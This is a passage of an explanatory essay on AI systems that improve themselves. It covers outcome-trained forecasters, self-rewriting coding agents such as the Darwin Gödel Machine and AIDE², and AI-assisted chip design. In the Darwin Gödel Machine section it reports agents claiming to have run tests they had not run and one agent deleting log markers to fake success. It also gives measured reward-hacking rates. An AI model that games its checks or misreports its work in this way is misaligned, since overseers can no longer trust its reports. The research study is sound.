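| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Brier reward | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, market price 0.151 |

The last trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but closed only about two-fifths of the gap between its starting score and the market's. Its score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question. A model trained on the same questions with a different algorithm scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was small enough to be due to chance.

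Ranking pairs of forecasts can reward overconfidence, which the Brier reward avoids. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% will rank above a forecast of 60% in 70% of cases, even though its average Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.22). This may be why the DeepSeek model's forecasts became more extreme in the first experiment. The share that were very accurate rose from 23% to 33%, while the share that were badly wrong rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

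A detail of the training algorithm can bring back the same flaw. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the average score for a question and then divides the result by how much the scores vary. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 99% once. The 99% answer scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't. Over ten such events it gains about 0.09 and loses 0.17, so training should favor the 90% answer. But the division makes every win count the same as every loss, so training favors the 99% answer, which scores better nine times out of ten. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it.

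### Turning news into questions

Prediction markets have too few questions to train a large model, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model with bad reasoning will often get those right by chance and be rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore generated questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister.

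One language model wrote three questions on each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model threw out questions that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best one per article and removed hints. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, despite instructions not to include it. After all the filters, 52,183 questions remained, 7% of those written.

Filtering the questions mattered more than the number of questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped after the researchers removed hints of the answer from the questions. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 with only the hints removed.

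Chandak and colleagues also had to change the reward. At first, the model stated its confidence *q* in each written answer and scored 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was right and −*q*² if it was wrong. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scored 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for stating no confidence, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which made even unlikely guesses worthwhile, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer, the model still scores best on average by stating its confidence honestly.

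On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting, so it had learned a more general skill than interpreting news.

### Experiments in 2026

Later work used larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model beat a Qwen model seven times its size.

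In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the background articles before training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model search for its own evidence during training, so the reward also shaped how it searched. They used about 2,100 Polymarket questions. Over training, the model's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration improved by 30–40%.

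It scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. The saving is impressive, but a difference of 0.002 on so few questions is no evidence that it forecasts better. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were presumably hard, and neither model seems to have shown much skill in predicting the answers.

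### How AI compares with skilled people

The usual human standard is the "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI systems on events that haven't happened yet. Its organisers adjust the Brier scores for difficulty, because different forecasters answer different questions. In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

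Parity may have come a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which depend more on judgement than the other half of the test, drawn from economic and other data series. For Cassi, the *p*-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would be common between equally good forecasters.

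However, the human scores date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the machines with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. The institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

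On market questions, forecasters can see the current market price and copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, checked whether any of the 527 entries had done better than the price. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did reliably better after allowing for the number of tests. Near-equal scores on these questions may therefore mean only that people's and machines' forecasts are both close to the market price.

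The platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means the two groups did equally well. By spring 2026, Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points, with a margin of error that included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

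An AI also won the summer's Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as open to new and experienced forecasters, with new questions every week. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among several hundred entrants on 5 September 2026. With so many entrants, the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

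The best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as the best people on questions that have clear answers within a few months. They are probably weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that models did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rated AI below top superforecasters in late 2026. People need conditional forecasts to choose between policies or research projects.

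### Waiting for the answer

If every question takes six months to resolve, a model can complete only two successive rounds of forecasting and learning a year. It forecasts in January, learns from the outcomes in July, then makes better forecasts and learns from those the following January. Adding questions makes each round more informative but no shorter.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version of the loop that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and trains on them as outcomes come in. If every question took six months to resolve, the system would store about 370,000 forecasts before it learned anything from the first. Questions that resolve sooner allow a faster loop. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on 1,028 events, the median forecast horizon is eight days, so a model could complete about 45 such rounds in a year.

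Training on eight-day questions may not teach a model to forecast years ahead. Over eight days, knowing the latest news and expecting little to change is often enough, while over several years slow trends and rare shocks matter more. After training, Chandak and colleagues' model gave more consistent probabilities for events as far off as 2028. Consistency is a useful sign, but a model that gives an event a 1% chance by 2027 and a 2% chance by 2028 is consistent and may still be badly wrong. Chaos will also keep some distant events unpredictable, however much the model is trained.

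### Learning from questions about the past

Most researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but that the model hasn't read about. For example, a model whose training text ends in April still has to predict the result of an election held in June. Researchers can run through thousands of questions about such events in a few days, provided nothing reveals the answers to the model.

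It is hard to keep the answers out of the material a model is given. Chandak and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper about pitfalls in evaluating AI forecasters, in which Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned about search engines in particular. A search engine can restrict results to articles published before a certain date, but a newspaper may have updated an article after that date. The order of the results can also hint at the answer. For example, a page about an obscure politician may rank highly only because he later became prime minister. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model nothing from the month before a question resolved.

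The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher in March collects questions like "Will this minister resign by December?" and keeps only those with known answers. Every answer will be yes, because nobody can be sure of a no until December. In their reinforcement learning paper, Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also showed the model the training questions in date order and only once each, because with repeated passes it began to memorise outcomes instead of learning to forecast them.

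The supply of past questions also runs out. When a developer trains a new base model on more recent text, that text may contain the answers to last year's questions, which then test memory instead of forecasting. Only questions resolved between the end of the training text and the present are usable, and that period is short when a model is new.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may act on forecasts made in a live loop, a problem that doesn't arise with past questions. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on financial markets, because customers use them to trade.

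A proper score doesn't protect against this. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm, and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.0475, which is better. Training would therefore favour the forecast that causes the bank run, because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Keeping forecasts secret until the questions resolve would remove the incentive, but it would also make them useless for decisions.

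### Where the improvement came from

The trained models in these experiments improved by roughly 7–27%, and comparisons with the control models suggest that much of the gain came from the outcomes. Most of the trained models started well behind the leading general models and ended up roughly level with them. The experiments therefore show that a small model can learn from outcomes to forecast about as well as a large one, but they provide much less evidence about whether the best models can improve in the same way.

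General progress has brought improvements of a similar size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best score on ForecastBench, where lower is better, falls by about 13%, from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 for one tested a year later. Access to relevant news through search also raised accuracy by 9–18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tried.

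The top-ranked systems add a "scaffold" to a language model. This is software that plans the research, runs the searches and combines several forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical AI superforecaster as a frontier model with a scaffold. Metaculus enters its own bots with only a simple, nearly unchanged prompt and a news service. At least one of them had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. With that simple set-up, GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than o3, which was about eight months older. Better scaffolds therefore probably account for much of the recent gains in that contest, although the best entrants also had newer models.

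Companies use past outcomes to improve their scaffolds. They change a bot's instructions, rerun it on old questions with no memory of the answers, and keep the change if the forecasts improve. People still design most of these changes. Torchcast, which recently topped ForecastBench's preliminary table, combines its own trained models with commercial ones, but it hasn't published enough to show how much the training adds. On the public evidence, better base models, search and scaffolds explain most of the rise to human level, and the models' own learning from outcomes explains a smaller part.

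That learning is also barely recursive so far. In these experiments, the improved forecaster didn't write the next round of questions. Using a more capable model to write questions does help somewhat. When Chandak and colleagues did this, they got a usable question from about 41% of articles instead of 21%, at ten times the cost. But neither a better forecaster nor a larger supply of questions makes the outcomes known any sooner.

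The feedback could be much stronger if the events were AI experiments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict how the loss will fall during a training run from the run's settings. The outcomes may arrive within hours, and they bear directly on how to build the next model. After training on fewer than a thousand recorded runs, a model with only 2 billion parameters predicted loss curves about as well as Claude Opus 5, one of the leading models of mid-2026. A laboratory with a good forecaster could rank its ideas and use its compute on the most promising. Designs unlike any in the records will be the hardest to forecast, and they are also where a correct forecast would be most useful.

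## Programs that rewrite their own code and training methods

Forecasting how a training run will go helps only if someone then changes the training method. A program can make such changes itself, because its instructions are stored in files that it can read and edit, but it is harder to determine whether a change is an improvement.

### Changes that come with a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. One part of the program does its ordinary work. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its surroundings and a utility function, which puts a number on how well it is doing. The search looks for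 a proof that

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the old code and searching further

When the program finds such a proof, it switches to the new code. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the old code might have found later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. The design is recursive because the proof searcher is also code that the program can replace under the same rule, so a Gödel machine could get better at improving itself.

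According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version of such a program existed until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the later systems it describes rely on tests rather than proofs. An example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows why proofs are so hard to get. Suppose a rewrite gives a coding agent a tool for running tests. The tool may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up, even though it seems certain to help. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms about how a model with billions of parameters will respond to the tool's output on future tasks, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

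A program can prove that some rewrites are useful, for instance that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But the logician Henry Rice showed in the 1950s that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves in some particular way. Even where a proof exists, a blind search for it is hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are much longer.

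### Tests in place of proofs

The practical alternative is to run the new version on some tasks and keep it if it does well. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison gave an agent basic coding tools and let it edit its own code. Its score on part of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repair jobs from open-source Python projects, rose from 17% to 53%. Earlier researchers had used one agent to redesign another, but this agent redesigns itself, so getting better at coding may also help it make later edits, an effect the paper describes as "hopefully compounding".

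A good test score is much weaker evidence than a proof. Suppose a system tries 100 rewrites that have no effect on its performance, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The luckiest version will typically solve about 67% of them, and the system will keep it as a large improvement. Researchers can guard against this by retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

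### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a simple harness around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands and can view or overwrite files, but only whole files. The system keeps an archive of all the working agents it has produced.

In each cycle, the system chooses a parent agent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code to produce a child.

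The child then attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts more, for a total of 200. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. A poor agent may contain a feature that becomes useful later, and scores dipped twice in the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench.

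After 80 cycles, the best agent could replace a particular piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. It solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was nearly a third smaller, probably in part because the search had favoured agents that were lucky on those 50 tasks.

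Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row matters most for recursion. An improver that never changed still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not depend on the agent becoming a better improver, though the other 11 points are evidence that it did. In three runs on Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap on that benchmark is probably not just luck. The SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one run of each version, since each run took about two weeks.

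The final agent also did better in some settings that were not part of the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the final agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the first agent scored 19.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. Other transfers were weak. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. With either Claude model, that agent gained just over one point on Polyglot itself. The researchers count this as generalisation, but a gain that small could easily be noise.

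Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and in a related experiment the researchers had the system try to reduce this. They scored it with a program that looked for certain markers in the agents' logs. Sakana AI, a company where some of the researchers worked, reported that one agent cheated by removing the markers. The program then recorded a success, although the agent had not solved the problem.

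### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month, improves other programs but not its own code. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores any candidate (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle much like the one above. It draws programs from its database, favouring the better performers (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), and a language model proposes changes to them. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results, then adds the top-ranking correct programs to the database. To preserve variety, it can keep several separate populations or the best program of each type.

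People do a lot of the work before a run succeeds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evaluator scores solutions exactly against the goal as written, and the experts often realized what they had left out of it only when they saw the results.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small routine that runs on an AI chip, used in training its Gemini models. The kernel splits large matrix multiplications into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block sizes. DeepMind reported that this made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini also proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so the system slightly reduced the time needed to train its own successor.

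This feedback is real but very weak. A 23% speed-up cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel could therefore have saved only about 5%. Faster training also does not make Gemini better at writing kernels unless DeepMind spends the saving on more training. By the formula given earlier, 1% more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 nats per token by less than 0.0004.

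*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's many other uses. Small savings can add up, but each program solves its own problem, so a good rule for block sizes does not help AlphaEvolve find a better schedule.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called "autoresearch" in March 2026. It uses a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits one file, which contains the model's design and training method, then trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on text kept out of training. It keeps the change if the loss fell and undoes it otherwise. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. According to techntrek (2026), the agent may not change the data or the program that measures the loss. A person writes the instructions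 on what to explore.

The score is log loss in bits per byte of text, so the agent can change the model's vocabulary without distorting the comparison. A model with a loss of 4 bits per 4-byte token predicts as well as one with a loss of 5 bits per 5-byte token, although its loss per token is lower. Because training time is also fixed, autoresearch comes close to measuring predictive capacity as defined earlier. But after hundreds of experiments on the same held-out text, the agent will probably have kept some changes that help only on that text.

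Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The newsletter writer adlrocha warns in *Auto-research* that the five-minute limit tunes the method to one processor and that results do not carry over to other machines. Karpathy's test suggests that at least some results carry over to larger models.

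A separate agent does this research, not the small model. The agent gets no better at research over the course of the experiments, except through any notes it keeps on what it has tried. So autoresearch improves a predictor without being recursive.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes a wider test with ten research code repositories, in which an agent has four hours on a graphics processor to improve a training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and their results depended heavily on how much reasoning they could do.

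### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI makes AIDE, an agent that does machine-learning research by repeatedly editing and testing code. In July 2026 the company announced AIDE², which applies the same method to the agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes in full how AIDE² works.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or writing a scheduling program, each with a fixed dollar budget, and sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and AIDE² keeps the new version only if its results score better on hidden data. The research agent therefore cannot tune its answers to the data used to choose between versions. Because the budget is fixed, a better score has to come from better use of the money.

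In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, and every prompt contained the full history of its work. The final agent spread its effort over five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Every five steps, it took the best solution and tried to improve it with a different strategy. It also replaced the full history with short summaries, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. Smaller prompts cost less, so the agent could often take more steps for the same money.

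One rule the agent added was meant to stop it from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but the rule changed no choices when the researchers replayed it on other tasks. The agent also patched a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as a repair, which seems fair, but some of the higher grade on that task may have come from the patch and not from better research.

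The gains transferred to four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting. The final agent did at least as well as Weco's production agent on all four, but an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of them.

The researchers also measured reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They had agents write faster kernels, then checked whether the speed-up survived inside a real training program. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the production agent. The final and production agents differ by only three cases out of 38. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) gives Weco's July figures for the same three agents as 63%, 34% and 42%. The agents rank in the same order, but the exact rates evidently depend on details of the measurement.

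In the main run, AIDE² improved the research agent seven times, but the agent in the outer loop was always Weco's production agent, which people had built. To find out whether the better researcher was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent for another three. Both started by rewriting the same agent.

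The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out chance. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much. Weco's staff carried out all these runs and built the agent used for comparison, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

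### Better at the task, or better at improving

| System | Score on the task | Gains elsewhere | Better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Large in some tests, slight in others | Probably: 50% against 39% with a fixed improver |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernel 23% faster | Each program solves its own problem | Hardly: its successor model takes 1% less time to train |
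| Autoresearch | 20 useful changes from 700 experiments | Larger model trains 11% faster | No: the agent stays the same |
| AIDE² | 0.703 to 0.778 | At least level with the production agent on four benchmarks | Unclear: 0.780 against 0.782 |

Only the last column bears directly on whether a system's improvements help it improve further, and it has the least evidence. One reason is that most of these systems select for high scores, on the assumption that agents with high scores will also be good at making improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues state this assumption openly, arguing that an agent that codes better should also be better at editing its own code. That is plausible, but repairing a bug in someone else's project is a different task from deciding what a coding agent needs next.

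A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects more directly for agents that are good at producing better agents. It scores an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 45%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 48%. A system that uses only the agents' own scores would select the first, even though the second has produced better descendants. Barnett, Meister and Rainey selected whole lineages of bacteria for a similar reason.

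The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change how it chooses parents or manages its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, with gains in several fields.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a formal condition for sustained self-improvement. They start from John von Neumann's idea, developed in the late 1940s, that machines which build other machines have a critical size. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. The self-copying machine von Neumann designed contained a description of the whole machine, which it followed to build its offspring and then copied into the offspring.

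Programs can do the same. A "quine" is a program that prints its own code, using a stored template both as instructions and as text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene extends this to much more than printing. Take any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes. Then there is a program *e* such that

running *e* gives the same results as running *f*(*e*)

In effect, *e* can obtain its own code and do with it whatever *f* prescribes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose a procedure with three steps:

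*f*(*x*) = modify(evaluate(simulate *x* for *T* steps))

The theorem then supplies a program that simulates itself for a limited time, judges the result and produces a modified version, which does the same. A system crosses the "introspection threshold" when it has this structure. They conjecture that no system can keep modifying itself recursively without this structure.

These premises do not imply compounding gains, because Kleene's theorem holds for any such *f*, including useless ones. If the modifying step only adds a blank line, the program crosses the threshold but gains nothing, like de Blanc's machine that adds one to its model number.

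Zhang, Yuan and Zhang get improvement only by assuming that the modifying step makes each version better than the last, which is the point in question. Even under that assumption, the gains would not necessarily compound, because each could be smaller than the one before, as in Good's argument. They acknowledge that their condition does not guarantee better performance, and they report a proof that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. But they also claim informally that systems at or above the threshold achieve sustained gains, which their theorems do not support.

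The claim that the structure is *necessary* is also limited, because the theorem behind it covers only self-contained programs that can turn themselves into any program. A useful system needs neither property. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an ordinary operating system to read its code from a disk, and it could keep improving for a long time without being able to become every possible program. Barnett's bacteria also became much better at switching without simulating themselves before they mutated.

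### The same model and the same test

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's description of today's agents is better supported. An agent's behaviour depends on its harness and on the language model inside it, and agents that rewrite their own code change only the harness. In all four systems, the model that proposed the changes had the same parameters at the end of a run as at the start.

A better harness helps a model use the ability it already has, and some models gain more than others. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final harness added 10 points with OpenAI's o3-mini, 30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A stronger model may therefore gain more from the same harness, but the loop could not produce a stronger model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like a later version to rewrite the script that trains its model. They left this out because training such a model takes so much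 computation.

People also chose the test and kept it fixed throughout each run. As agents approach the highest possible score, real improvements become harder to tell from luck. The test also scores only what its designers thought to measure. A researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) says that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that a loop may stop after the first round if the AI cannot tell whether its results are good. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the gains continue to compound beyond benchmarks like these.

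Srikanth and colleagues cite several 2026 projects that loosen one restriction or the other. Some adjust a model's parameters together with its harness, and at least one lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. An evolving evaluator can keep setting harder problems after a fixed test would have run out of them. But if the agents can influence the evaluator, they may also raise their scores by making the test easier.

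## Using AI to design the chips it runs on

A program that rewrites its own code still runs on whatever chips its owners have. AI systems now help design better chips, which would let those owners do more calculation with the same money and electricity. They could then train larger models and run more copies of each, although this would not raise predictive capacity as defined earlier, which holds computation fixed. Each round of this feedback is slow because making and installing the chips takes time.

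### From a design to a working data centre

| Stage | What happens | Where AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the calculating units, memory and connections | Language models have designed small processors in tests |
| Circuit design | Engineers describe each circuit in code | Language models have rewritten circuits for OpenAI and AMD |
| Verification | Engineers check that the code does what the specification requires | Models run checking tools on their own changes |
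| Layout | Software turns the code into logic gates, places them and draws the wires | AlphaChip has placed large blocks on Google's chips |
| Manufacture | A factory builds the chips on silicon wafers and packages them | Mostly narrow tasks, such as spotting defects |
| Deployment | Engineers test the chips, write low-level programs for them and install them | AlphaEvolve has sped up some of those programs |

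Designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. It gives the average design cost as $600–650 million for the "3nm" generation of manufacturing, and attributes roughly 50–70% of design costs to human labour. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to automate this work, so it has a reason to stress the expense. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives a similar time, two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory.

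### AlphaChip

The best-known attempt to automate part of chip design is AlphaChip, a Google system that places macros. These are large ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays, which sit among millions of much smaller logic cells. A bad arrangement needs longer wires, which waste power and delay signals.

AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. Another program then arranges the small cells in clusters and scores the result. With the weights that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used, the score is

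proxy cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how crowded the cells are, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. A lower cost gives a higher reward. The network receives the reward only after placing the last macro, so it gets a single number for a hundred or more decisions and needs many attempts to learn which were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for this inefficiency.

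In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google's researchers claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those made by people, on all the main measures. Training on earlier chips was central to their case. On one open-source processor, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a network trained on other chip blocks could reach in six.

Google has used AlphaChip to design layouts for several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next chip, Trillium. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

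### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. One of these was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that moves blocks at random, keeps improvements and accepts fewer bad moves over time. Researchers at Google claimed in a 2022 study that annealing beat AlphaChip when properly set up, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues raised similar doubts in 2023. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then reviewed both studies and accused Google's team of questionable research practices.

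Goldie and colleagues deny this. They point out that Markov co-wrote the 2022 study but did not say so in his review, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding their paper. They also listed faults in the 2023 experiment, which Cheng and colleagues have since repeated with changes that address most of those faults.

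| Google's objection to the first experiment | What the critics did in the new one |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no practice on earlier blocks | They used the network Google released, which had trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| It had 26 processes collecting experience, not 512 | They used 256 and allowed more time |
| Training stopped too early | They doubled the suggested number of rounds and repeated failed runs |
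| The chips used old 45nm and 12nm processes | They added 7nm designs |

The new experiment compared the methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of those designs, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computation as annealing.

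A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Goldie and colleagues had objected to such comparisons because newer commercial software might include ideas from AlphaChip. But Cheng's team also tried the tool's 2019 version, which came out before Google published its method. On a 7nm processor, that version produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, though its timing was somewhat worse.

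The proxy cost that AlphaChip learned to improve may be part of the problem, because it only loosely reflected what engineers wanted. On another 7nm processor, a human expert's layout had a proxy cost of 1.19, much worse than AlphaChip's 0.91. Yet the expert's wires were 27% shorter, and the total delay of its late signals was only a quarter of AlphaChip's. Across 30 good AlphaChip layouts, the proxy cost was almost unrelated to the timing of the finished design.

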